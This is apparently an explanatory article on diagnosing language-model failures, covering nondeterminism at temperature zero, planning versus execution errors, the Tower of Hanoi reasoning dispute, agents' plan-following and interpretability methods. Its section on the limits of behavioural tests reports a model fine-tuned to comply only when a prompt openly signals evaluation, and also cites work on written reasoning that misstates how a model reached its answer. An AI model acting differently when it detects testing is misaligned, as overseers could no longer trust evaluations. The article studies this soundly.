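To measure the effect, the company gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", presumably because the two continuations had almost equal scores and rounding reversed their order. After engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. On a smaller model, the best version of this fix increased the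 time to run a test workload from 26 to 42 seconds.

So rounding matters mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. In the dog sentence, let $g = \log P(\text{is}) - \log P(\text{are})$. If these are the only two likely tokens and the program samples at temperature one, the wrong verb appears with probability

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}.$$

At temperature one, the model picks the wrong token 95% of the time when $g = -3$, but only 52% of the time when $g = -0.1$. At temperature zero, it fails every time in both cases, unless rounding reverses the smaller gap. Consistent failure at temperature zero may therefore reflect only a very slight preference for the wrong token. Ten failures in a row at temperature one are better evidence of a strong preference.

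With the fix in place, the system is fully deterministic, so repeating the same prompt adds no information. A thousand identical answers count as one trial, and the bounds above no longer apply.

### Ten failures and two explanations

Suppose now that the trials are independent and the prompt has failed all ten times. Was the plan bad, or did the model carry out a good plan badly? Suppose also that either fault would make the prompt fail on 95% of trials. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observations are under each explanation:

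$$\frac{P(\text{10 failures} \mid \text{planning fault})}{P(\text{10 failures} \mid \text{execution fault})} = \frac{0.95^{10}}{0.95^{10}} = 1.$$

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result should not change anyone's opinion. Someone who thought a planning fault was three times as likely as an execution fault before the test should still think so after a thousand such failures.

The same ten failures are strong evidence that the prompt fails persistently rather than by bad luck. If it failed only half the time, ten failures in a row would have a probability of about 0.001, compared with 0.60 for either of the persistent faults, a ratio of about 600 to 1. Repetition establishes a stable property of the system under the test conditions, but it does not show which part is responsible.

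Repeated trials could distinguish a planning fault from an execution fault if the two predicted different failure rates. If an execution fault caused failure on only 80% of trials, ten failures in a row would favour planning by about 5.6 to 1. But there is usually no reason to expect those particular rates, since a model can repeat the same arithmetic mistake or the same bad plan every time.

The cause of a repeated failure may lie outside the model. Kimi K2.6 came last in Podivilov and colleagues' ranking largely because it kept sending tools malformed arguments, which they traced to a parsing bug at the service hosting it. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, an agent that handles a task correctly may also fail it on every run. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier work had found errors, such as incorrect answers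 and ambiguous instructions, in the other 24.

Khurana concludes from the three-run results that Sonnet's remaining failures mostly require "architectural rather than statistical solutions". The counts above suggest that running the system again will probably not fix them. But they don't show that changing the architecture would, since a gap in the model's knowledge or an error in the benchmark would give the same counts.

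In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected factual questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times, once with greedy selection and 15 times at temperature 0.5. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A standard error-detection method, which measures how much the meaning of the answers varies, scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating varying errors from correct answers, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. For consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, because the answers vary as little when a model is always wrong in the same way as when it is always right. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be responsible, but they leave the causes open.

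### Changing the input

Repeating a prompt can't distinguish between explanations that all predict the same result. A better test uses an input for which their predictions differ. The three explanations for the wrong verb in the dog sentence all predict "are" for the first sentence below, but their predictions differ for the other two.

| Sentence, followed by "Now there" | Correct verb | Took "left" as "remained" | Defaulted to "are" | Had the number, did not use it |
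|---|---|---|---|---|
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. | is | are | are | are |
| There were 5 dogs but 1 left. | are | is | are | are |
| There were 2 dogs but 1 left. | is | is | are | are |

If the model wrote "is" for both of the other sentences, only the misreading would fit, out of the three accounts. Testing one new sentence can shift the odds more than any number of repetitions of the original. If a misreading produced "are" on 10% of trials with the third sentence and the other accounts produced it on 95%, a single "are" would favor each of the other accounts over the misreading by 9.5 to 1. Each new sentence still needs several trials, because a single result may be due to chance.

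The last two columns are identical, and they will stay identical whatever numbers we choose, as long as both accounts end in "are". To tell the accounts apart, we need either to look inside the model or to run an experiment that supplies the missing step.

Published tests usually change the wording instead. In Riasat (2026), *When Stability Fails*, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to pick the 20 most promising of 127 genes from a table of statistics, ten times each at temperature zero. Each model gave the same result in all ten runs. Agreement with a reference list, measured as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.14 for GPT-5.2, 1.00 for Gemini and 0.00 for Claude. But the reference ranked genes by statistical significance alone, and the prompt also asked for effect size, so GPT-5.2's low score may partly come from following the prompt.

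A second version of the prompt produced gene lists whose overlap with the first version's was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. Riasat presents this as sensitivity to minor wording, but concedes that the emphasis differed. The second prompt's instruction was to rank mainly by effect size, so Gemini may have been right to change almost its entire list. Claude's result is stranger, because the new ranking rule made no difference. In a separate ranking task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. These results suggest that Claude was not ranking the genes from the data, which ten identical answers to one prompt could not have shown. The reason is less clear, because the same pattern would appear whether Claude ignored the table or the script failed to deliver it.

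Rabanser and colleagues used closer paraphrases, five for each task, and found that sensitivity to them varied considerably between models. Most of the same models handled simulated tool failures and changes of data format well. Their measure compares average accuracy before and after rewording, so a model that fails just as many tasks after rewording, but different ones, gets a perfect score. Diagnosing a particular failure therefore requires comparing results task by task. If a paraphrase makes a failure disappear, the original wording was necessary for that failure, but this doesn't show that the model misread it, because the new wording may have suggested a better plan.

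Changing the system can also suggest which part causes a failure. When Khurana switched off the step in which the system criticises its own plan, DeepSeek's pass rate on the database questions rose from 61% to 68%. DeepSeek's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three runs, so a gap of 7 points is about twice the typical difference between two single runs. The criticism step probably did harm on these simple questions, but the comparison used only one run of each version, so the gap could be due to chance. Another option is to replace the model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. That makes it unlikely that most of the questions were at fault, although the larger model may have known more.

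### Failures that come and go

A prompt can fail only sometimes even when random token selection is working as intended. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning and is equally likely to start with a good plan or a bad one. It will fail about half the time. The random draw decides which plan appears, but the fault is that the model assigns the bad plan as high a probability as the good one. An arithmetic step that goes wrong on half of all runs would give the same mixture of passes and failures, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

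Scores can vary widely between runs even without randomness in token selection. Potatmitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three strategies on three benchmarks. Scores varied about as much between runs at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases they varied more at zero. The researchers mention batching, other features of the provider's infrastructure and randomness built into the strategies as possible sources. Better prompts and more lenient answer parsing raised average scores but didn't change the variation.

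In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Some strategies search for a solution by using an evaluator to rate partial ones. When Potamitis and colleagues replaced the usual fallible evaluator with one that was always right, scores rose and varied less from run to run. Errors in judging partial solutions had therefore caused some of the inconsistency, well before the system wrote its final answer.

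Agents add more possible sources of variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar kinds of actions from run to run but in varying order. They call for more stable planning and execution but don't separate the two. In AgentLens, another language model plays the user, so a session may pass on one run and fail on the next because the simulated user behaved differently.

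Rerunning a prompt at temperature zero tests whether its failures depend on random token selection. If a prompt that fails half the time at temperature one never fails at temperature zero, random selection was necessary for the failures, but the model still gave the wrong continuation a good deal of probability, for reasons the test doesn't reveal. If it fails every time at temperature zero, the model's most probable tokens lead to the failure. If it still fails about half the time, the variation comes from somewhere else, such as the server's arithmetic, a tool or a simulated user.

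## Can inputs and outputs alone separate planning from execution?

Changing a failed prompt can sometimes show whether the model made a bad plan or carried out a good one badly, which repeating the same prompt cannot do. If a model fails when it has to work out the steps itself, an experimenter can write the steps into the prompt and see whether it still fails.

### A task with the planning taken out

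Sinha and colleagues built a task on this idea. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from -99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The named word is the plan, because it determines what to look up, and the dictionary is the knowledge. The researchers define any remaining error as a failure of execution.

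They ran Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion on 100 sequences each, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but accuracy over a whole sequence fell quickly. Within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences.

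When Sinha and colleagues tested lookup and arithmetic separately, with no total to maintain, the models stayed nearly perfect over many turns. When they supplied the numbers and asked only for a running total, accuracy declined slowly, and the full task was harder still. So the difficulty lies mostly in keeping the total up to date while looking up numbers. Formatting errors explain a smaller part of the failures. Roughly a tenth of answers broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B did so more often because it wrote its working inside the answer tags. The researchers count these answers as errors, although the model may have added correctly.

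### Edited histories

The models also got worse at individual turns as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues score a turn as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so an old mistake does not count twice. They considered that long inputs might be harder to use, or that a model might be more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its earlier ones. In an ordinary run, input length and the number of earlier mistakes usually increase together.

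To separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. They varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the conversation the same length, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Length could explain this drop, since the history contained no mistakes. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect with a correct history but got worse as the errors increased. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

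An outsider with only text access could run this experiment. Because it intervenes on the history, it establishes that errors there cause later errors, though how they do so is less clear. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model continues the pattern in front of it, much as it learns from examples in a prompt. But the results would look similar if inconsistent totals made it harder for the model to find the number to start from.

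### How small errors limit long tasks

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps without error is $p^t$. To find the length $H$ at which that chance has dropped to some level $s$, set the two equal and take logarithms:

$$p^{H} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H\ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

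Sinha and colleagues call $H$ the horizon length. For a 50% chance of success, it is $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps at $p = 0.99$ and about 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. Improving from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long, though a test of single steps would barely show the difference.

In 2025 the researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn, with written reasoning allowed, and still give the right total 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, those lengths correspond to error rates of about one in 9,800 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 540.

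The formula assumes constant accuracy, which the edited histories showed to be false for the running-sum task, but it is still a useful baseline. If Qwen3-32B had started at 99% accuracy and stayed there, 86% of its sequences would have been free of errors after 15 turns. The actual figure was below 50%, so a steady 1% error rate does not explain the result.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

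In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. A larger disk may never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

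Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models started to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm into the prompt for two of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general reasoning ability beyond a certain complexity.

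*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen credits largely to Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Some models had stopped partway and written that they were doing so to avoid a very long answer. The larger versions of River Crossing, a puzzle about getting people across a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules, had no solution, yet the tests marked models down for not solving them. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

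Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that the first wrong move usually came long before any length limit could matter. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, it came at around move 40. Lawsen himself estimates that 64,000 tokens can fit the moves of a 12- or 13-disk solution, so the token limit cannot explain failures at eight disks. Some models may have given up early, but that does not explain illegal moves.

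The horizon formula offers another explanation. Suppose that half of all attempts contain an error by move 100, which means a per-move accuracy of about 99.3%. Then the chance of a perfect solution is:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 41% |
| 8 | 255 | 17% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Accuracy collapses here even though the model is equally good at every move. Sinha and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the models know the right plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, but then slip while carrying it out. Supplying the algorithm did not help, which fits this interpretation well, because a model that lacked only the plan should have improved.

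However, a constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, where the table predicts 81%. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. At a constant error rate, the number of disks should not affect when the first mistake comes. River Crossing fits a constant error rate even less well. With three pairs of people, the solution takes only 11 trips, and Claude produced about four valid ones. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of this puzzle. Their experiments did not include a version that supplied the plan for it, so a planning failure remains a good candidate.

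The dispute continued into 2026. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed again, following the curve expected from accumulating small random errors, and the paper counts this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine puzzles on newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and still describes a collapse of reasoning. It attributes the collapse to the models losing track of the puzzle's state, which Sinha and colleagues would call a failure of execution, so part of the disagreement is about what to call reasoning.

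The error curve doesn't show why a step failed, because the probability $p$ covers every kind of error. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B that went well for 22 moves and then made an illegal move with disk 5. The paper classifies this as a failure to manage the state of the puzzle. But the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, including the 23rd, so disk 5 was also the wrong disk to choose. The model may have lost its place in a procedure it knew, or it may never have had a procedure and only continued a familiar pattern until the pattern ran out. *LEAD* (2026) can narrow down the cause by giving the model the strategy and requiring it to write the resulting position after every move, which separates errors in choosing a move from errors in tracking the position.

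### Do agents follow the plans they write?

Many agents write a plan before they act, so researchers can compare the plan with what the agents then do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studies three set-ups. In the simplest, a loop called ReAct, the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In the second, the model writes a plan first and then acts in the same loop with the plan in its context. In the third, the model only names one of four kinds of plan, and a program written for that kind controls the work. For a hierarchical plan, for example, the program splits the task into subgoals and gives each to a separate worker.

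DeepSeek-V4-Flash often did not follow a plan that was only present in its context. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it carried out its planned steps in order in 27% of runs. The rate was 37% for plans of four or five steps and zero for the few plans of eight to ten steps. An automatic checker produced these numbers, and it agreed only modestly with two human annotators (0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), which suggests that it is often debatable whether an agent followed its plan.

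The programs raised the success rate a great deal:

| How DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on ALFWorld | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 0.44 |
| ReAct with its own plan in the context | 0.48 |
| A program runs the kind of plan the model chose | 0.72 |
| A program runs a hierarchical plan on every task | 0.84 |
| A program runs a search plan on every task | 0.92 |

Oota and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.48 to 0.92. In the search set-up, however, the system writes several plans, tries them all and has a judge choose the best attempt, so it gets more chances. As a control, they ran plain ReAct three times and let the same judge choose. Search still led by 0.12 to 0.38, depending on the model, so the extra attempts account for only part of the gain. The comparison between 0.48 and 0.72 is closest to the question in the title, because the model chose its own kind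 of plan in both cases. That gain did not appear on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, where the same model scored 0.47 with a plan in its context and 0.46 with the matching program.

Bad plans do not seem to explain the low score when a plan is in the context. A Gemma model rated those plans 2.84 out of 3, as high as any, while the plans for search got 2.53. But the ratings barely correlated with success on individual tasks, so they may be a poor measure of whether a plan will work.

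It is also hard to attribute the whole gain to better execution, because the programs change the planning too. One of them rewrites the remaining plan after every step, and with DeepSeek the hierarchical program's plans averaged 13 steps, compared with three to six for the other programs. The study shows that agents often don't follow their written plans and that outside control can help a lot, but it does not measure how much of the original failure was due to execution alone.

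### When a supplied plan changes more than the plan

All these designs assume that supplying a plan changes nothing else in the model's computation. If that assumption is false, they can misestimate how often the model plans badly. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's own plan is good and $e$ the probability that it carries out a good plan correctly. If bad plans always fail, the model passes with probability $qe$. Suppose it passes 40% of the time on its own and 80% of the time with a good plan supplied. If the supplied plan changed nothing else, then $e = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, so half of the model's own plans were bad. But if the plan's text also made execution easier, and $e$ is only 0.6 without it, then $q = 0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$, and only a third were bad.

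*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) provides evidence that plans can have such side effects. St Sauver added plans of about 100 tokens to the prompts of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which refines all parts of its answer together instead of writing from left to right. Plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised LLaDA's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.6% to 87.2%, while plans by small Llama models lowered it by 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points. On small Sudoku puzzles, even Sonnet's plans could do harm. Early in the process, the plan's tokens received 1.8 times their proportional share of attention, which left less for the problem.

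LLaDA works differently from most language models, so its results may not carry over to them. St Sauver gave the same plans to an ordinary model too, Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 82.0% to 87.7%. But the best-performing plans also listed key numbers from the problem and warned of pitfalls, which would help a model that planned soundly but tended to misread the question. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that Llama had been bad at planning.

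A model can also misread or ignore a supplied plan. Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm in the prompt, but nothing forced the models to use it instead of a half-remembered solution. This is less of a problem in the running-sum task, because a model that looks up words other than those the plan specifies will almost certainly report the wrong total. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tasks are less constrained. Such tasks often have several good plans, and a model may depart from the supplied one and still succeed.

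Finally, if a model fails even when given the plan, something besides planning is wrong. The model may also plan badly on its own, and if it has both faults, fixing only one may leave the score unchanged.

### What written reasoning adds

A model that writes out its reasoning seems to offer a direct view of its plan. In their puzzle experiments, Shojaee and colleagues extracted every candidate solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and checked it with a simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the correct solutions came late, and on the hardest puzzles, Claude found none. The final answers alone would not have shown these patterns. This method requires access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI did not give for its o-series models, so the team chose Claude and DeepSeek for most experiments.

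Each token of a model's written reasoning becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can help cause the answer, and there is good evidence that it does. In the running-sum experiments, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one turn when it had to answer directly, whereas DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. St Sauver's plans show that the content of the text matters as well as its length. Plans with the wrong strategy lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 16.3 points, while plans with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1, presumably because the model could take the right numbers from the problem.

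The text a model writes may not accurately describe the computation that produced it. A model could settle on an answer for one reason and write down a different one. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier work that found discrepancies between reasoning and final answers, including a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Sinha and colleagues note that a correct answer can also follow from reasoning that contains two errors that cancel out. A wrong answer after a sensible stated plan therefore suggests an execution failure but doesn't establish one, because the model may not have been using that plan.

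The safest way to use written reasoning is to draw hypotheses from it and test them. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the Qwen3 reasoning models, which were not affected by earlier mistakes, never referred back to their previous answers. This suggested that seeing old answers might be causing mistakes in models that don't reason in writing. When they removed old turns from those models' histories, the models made fewer mistakes.

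Editing the reasoning and observing the answer is a more direct test. However, if an experimenter changes an answer in the history but leaves the correct reasoning above it, the two contradict each other, and the model's next mistake may come from that contradiction. For the Gemma 3 models, Sinha and colleagues therefore used a program to write false reasoning that matched the wrong answers. Accuracy still fell as the errors increased, but the researchers considered the set-up too hard to control and based their main conclusions on other experiments.

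### When no test can tell two faults apart

All the successes so far depended on finding an input for which two explanations predict different outputs. Statisticians call a hidden property identifiable if different values of it always lead to different observations. Let $\theta$ be a complete account of how a model works, $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that it gives output $y$ to input $x$, and $X$ the set of inputs tested. The mechanism $\theta$ is identifiable from $X$ if no other mechanism $\theta'$ satisfies

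$$P_{\theta'}(y \mid x) = P_{\theta}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } y.$$

For diagnosis we need less than this. It is enough if every mechanism that matches the outputs puts the fault in the same stage.

Even that can fail. Suppose a user asks for the sum of $a$ and $b$, and the model always returns the difference. Here are two ways it could happen:

- Model A plans to subtract and does so correctly: $a - b$.
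- Model B plans to add, but reverses the sign of the second number: $a + (-b)$.

Model A has a planning fault and model B an execution fault, and their answers agree for every pair of numbers. The same trick works in general. If a planner $g$ turns an input into a plan and an executor $h$ turns the plan into an output, then for any reversible relabelling $\varphi$ of the plans,

$$h(g(x)) = (h \circ \varphi^{-1})\big((\varphi \circ g)(x)\big).$$

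The right-hand side has a different planner and a different executor, but the output is the same for every $x$.

Supplying the plan can separate models A and B, as long as the assumption from the running-sum task holds. If the user writes "add the two numbers", A should return the right sum, while B will still reverse the sign. But suppose a model C has B's fault whenever it makes its own plan, and handles written instructions by a separate route that works properly. Given the instruction, C returns the right sum, as A does. A and C then agree on every input, with or without a plan, so no test of inputs and outputs can separate them.

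Model C illustrates complete equivalence. Most practical cases are milder, because two mechanisms agree only on the inputs someone happened to test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this milder case. Its subject is whether tests can show that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as intended, but the argument applies to other hidden properties. It makes three assumptions:

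- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible mechanisms include some that respond to cues correlated with being tested.
- At least two of them behave identically in all the tested situations, whatever the cues there, and differently in some others.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to those situations can determine which of the two mechanisms is present. If each possible response has the same probability under both mechanisms at every point in a tested conversation, then each complete conversation also has the same probability under both. Any score computed from the conversations therefore has the same distribution under both mechanisms.

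The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, so its interest depends on how plausible that assumption is. To show that the assumption can hold in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. When the prompt signalled this only implicitly, the model's behaviour diverged. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional result and does not claim that behavioural tests are useless.

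If mechanisms agree only on the tested inputs, a better-chosen input can distinguish them, but if they are completely equivalent, the tester has to look inside the model. Santos-Grueiro imagines three agents that cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere, a second merely follows the rails, and a third takes risky shortcuts when there are few rails. Running the same layouts again would never distinguish them. A single layout without rails could expose the second and third agents, and their routes might then show which is which.

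Testing cannot establish that two real language models give the same outputs on every input, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A tester who has tried many inputs without separating two explanations therefore cannot know whether no input would separate them or whether such an input exists but hasn't been tried. Partial agreement is common, though. Models that write equally good rhymes, for example, may still produce them through different internal processes.

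### The case for behavioural explanation

Some researchers think behaviour is the right thing to study in any case. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) compare two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Anyone who watched would notice the difference. The researchers think the usual mistake is to record only the final score, and they recommend studying whole sequences of actions and changing the environment to see what an agent depends on.

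In a robotics study, Raffin and colleagues compared walking controllers trained by trial and error with a simple oscillator that repeats fixed movements and ignores the robot's sensors. The two did about equally well on standard tests. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse, while the oscillator performed as before. The researchers could therefore learn something about mechanism, namely which controllers use the sensors, without examining the internals of either.

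Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that internal evidence is hard to interpret without behaviour. They discuss claims that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. To support a claim about belief, researchers often train a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. Friedman and Duede object that a successful probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a statement as true for present purposes. Philosophers separate the two by how they change across contexts, since belief should respond to evidence and acceptance to what is at stake. Probes can also fail in simple ways. For example, one trained on affirmative sentences did not work on negated ones.

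Their argument also applies to plans. A pattern of activity counts as a plan only if it does what a plan does, such as guiding several later steps and changing them when it changes. A researcher has to check that against the model's output. Because "planning" and "execution" name functions, finding either inside a model includes, by definition, some behavioural test. Such a test is also enough for many repairs. If an agent reliably succeeds once a program enforces its plan, its developer may not need to know why it failed before.

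But behavioural grounding cannot distinguish models A and C, because they behave alike in every context. The difference would still matter to someone trying to repair them. Retraining the planner to select addition would fix model A but leave model C unchanged, because C's planner already selects addition and the error occurs afterwards.

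## How are causes traced inside an open-weight model?

Models A and C in the last section return the same answer to every prompt, although A's internal plan is to subtract and C's is to add. A researcher who has downloaded the parameters can look for that difference in the models' internal activity. Reading the activity can show that a piece of information is present. To test whether the model uses that information, the researcher can change the activity and measure the output.

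### Reading a middle layer

The cheapest method is the logit lens. A model normally compares only its final vector with the stored vector $u_t$ of each token $t$. The logit lens makes the same comparison with the vector after layer $l$:

$$\text{logit}^{(l)}_t = h^{(l)} \cdot u_t.$$

At the word "there" in the dog sentence, this gives scores for "is" and "are" after every layer. If "is" scores higher up to layer 20 and "are" scores higher from layer 21 onwards, layer 21 added more to "are" than to "is". But Barez and colleagues point out that middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer, in which case the scores mean little. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate conversion for each layer. With either lens, a high score shows that the vector points towards a token, but later layers may not use that information.

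Probes can look for information that is not a next token, such as whether the model took "4 left" to mean that four dogs remained. The researcher records the activity $h$ at one layer and position for many sentences, labels each sentence, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{label} = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it, as in the story experiment by Hanna and Ameisen.

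A probe can also detect something other than what it is labeled as detecting. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of sentences in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on all of them may respond to the profession or to the gender, and only sentences with female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which. Similarly, in the dog sentence, a probe with enough capacity might do the subtraction itself from "5" and "4" and detect an answer that the model never computed.

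### A component's direct push on the answer

Because the final vector is a sum, the gap between "is" and "are" splits into one term for each component. If $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales the final vector, the MLP block in layer $l$ contributes

$$c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, m^{(l)} \cdot (u_{\text{is}} - u_{\text{are}}).$$

This method is called direct logit attribution. A term of $-2$ means the block moved the gap two units towards "are". The method also works for an attention head or a single neuron. With $\sigma$ held at its actual value, the terms add up to the whole gap.

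The method counts only what a component writes directly into the final vector. If the head that carries "5" and "4" to "there" writes nothing that favours either verb, it scores about zero, even though later layers could not select the verb without it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) notes that the method gets worse with distance from the output.

### Copying activity from one run into another

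To test whether the model uses what a component writes, activation patching needs two closely matched inputs that lead to different outputs. Suppose a model writes "are" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", but correctly writes "is" when "fled" replaces "left". The researcher then makes three runs and measures the gap $M = \log P(\text{is}) - \log P(\text{are})$ in each:

1. The "fled" sentence, saving the activity of every component. The gap is 3.0. This is the clean run.
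2. The "left" sentence. The gap is -1.0. This is the corrupted run.
3. The "left" sentence again, but with one head's output at "there" overwritten by the saved output from the clean run. The gap is 2.0.

Recovery is the fraction of the difference that the patch restores:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.75.$$

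In this invented example, the head recovers 75% of the gap, and "is" becomes about seven times as probable as "are". The head's output was therefore enough to change the verb in this sentence. But the failure may have begun earlier, since the head may only pass on an error from a lower layer. The component that produced the error might also recover 75%, so the percentages for different components need not add up to 100%. Barez and colleagues warn that the recovered fraction can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs score almost the same.

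Path patching narrows the change to a single connection. It replaces only what component $i$ sends to component $j$, while every other component still receives $i$'s original output:

$$s_{ij} = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with } i \to j \text{ replaced}).$$

If patching the head's connection to one MLP block changes the verb, and patching its direct connection to the output does not, the head acts through that block. There are far more connections than components, so researchers automate the search. A program called ACDC starts at the output, works backwards, and drops every connection whose effect is below a threshold. The remaining connections form a circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

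Results also depend on the direction of the patch. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare inserting a component's clean activity into the corrupted run with inserting its corrupted activity into the clean run. Roughly, the former tests whether the component is sufficient and the latter whether it is necessary. The two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

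$$\text{INT} = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted, patched}) - M(\text{clean, patched}) + M(\text{corrupted}).$$

The main test case is a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Few behaviours have been studied in as much detail as how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes such sentences. Inserting the clean activity of head 9 in layer 9 into a corrupted run raised the score for the right name by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered the score by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop.

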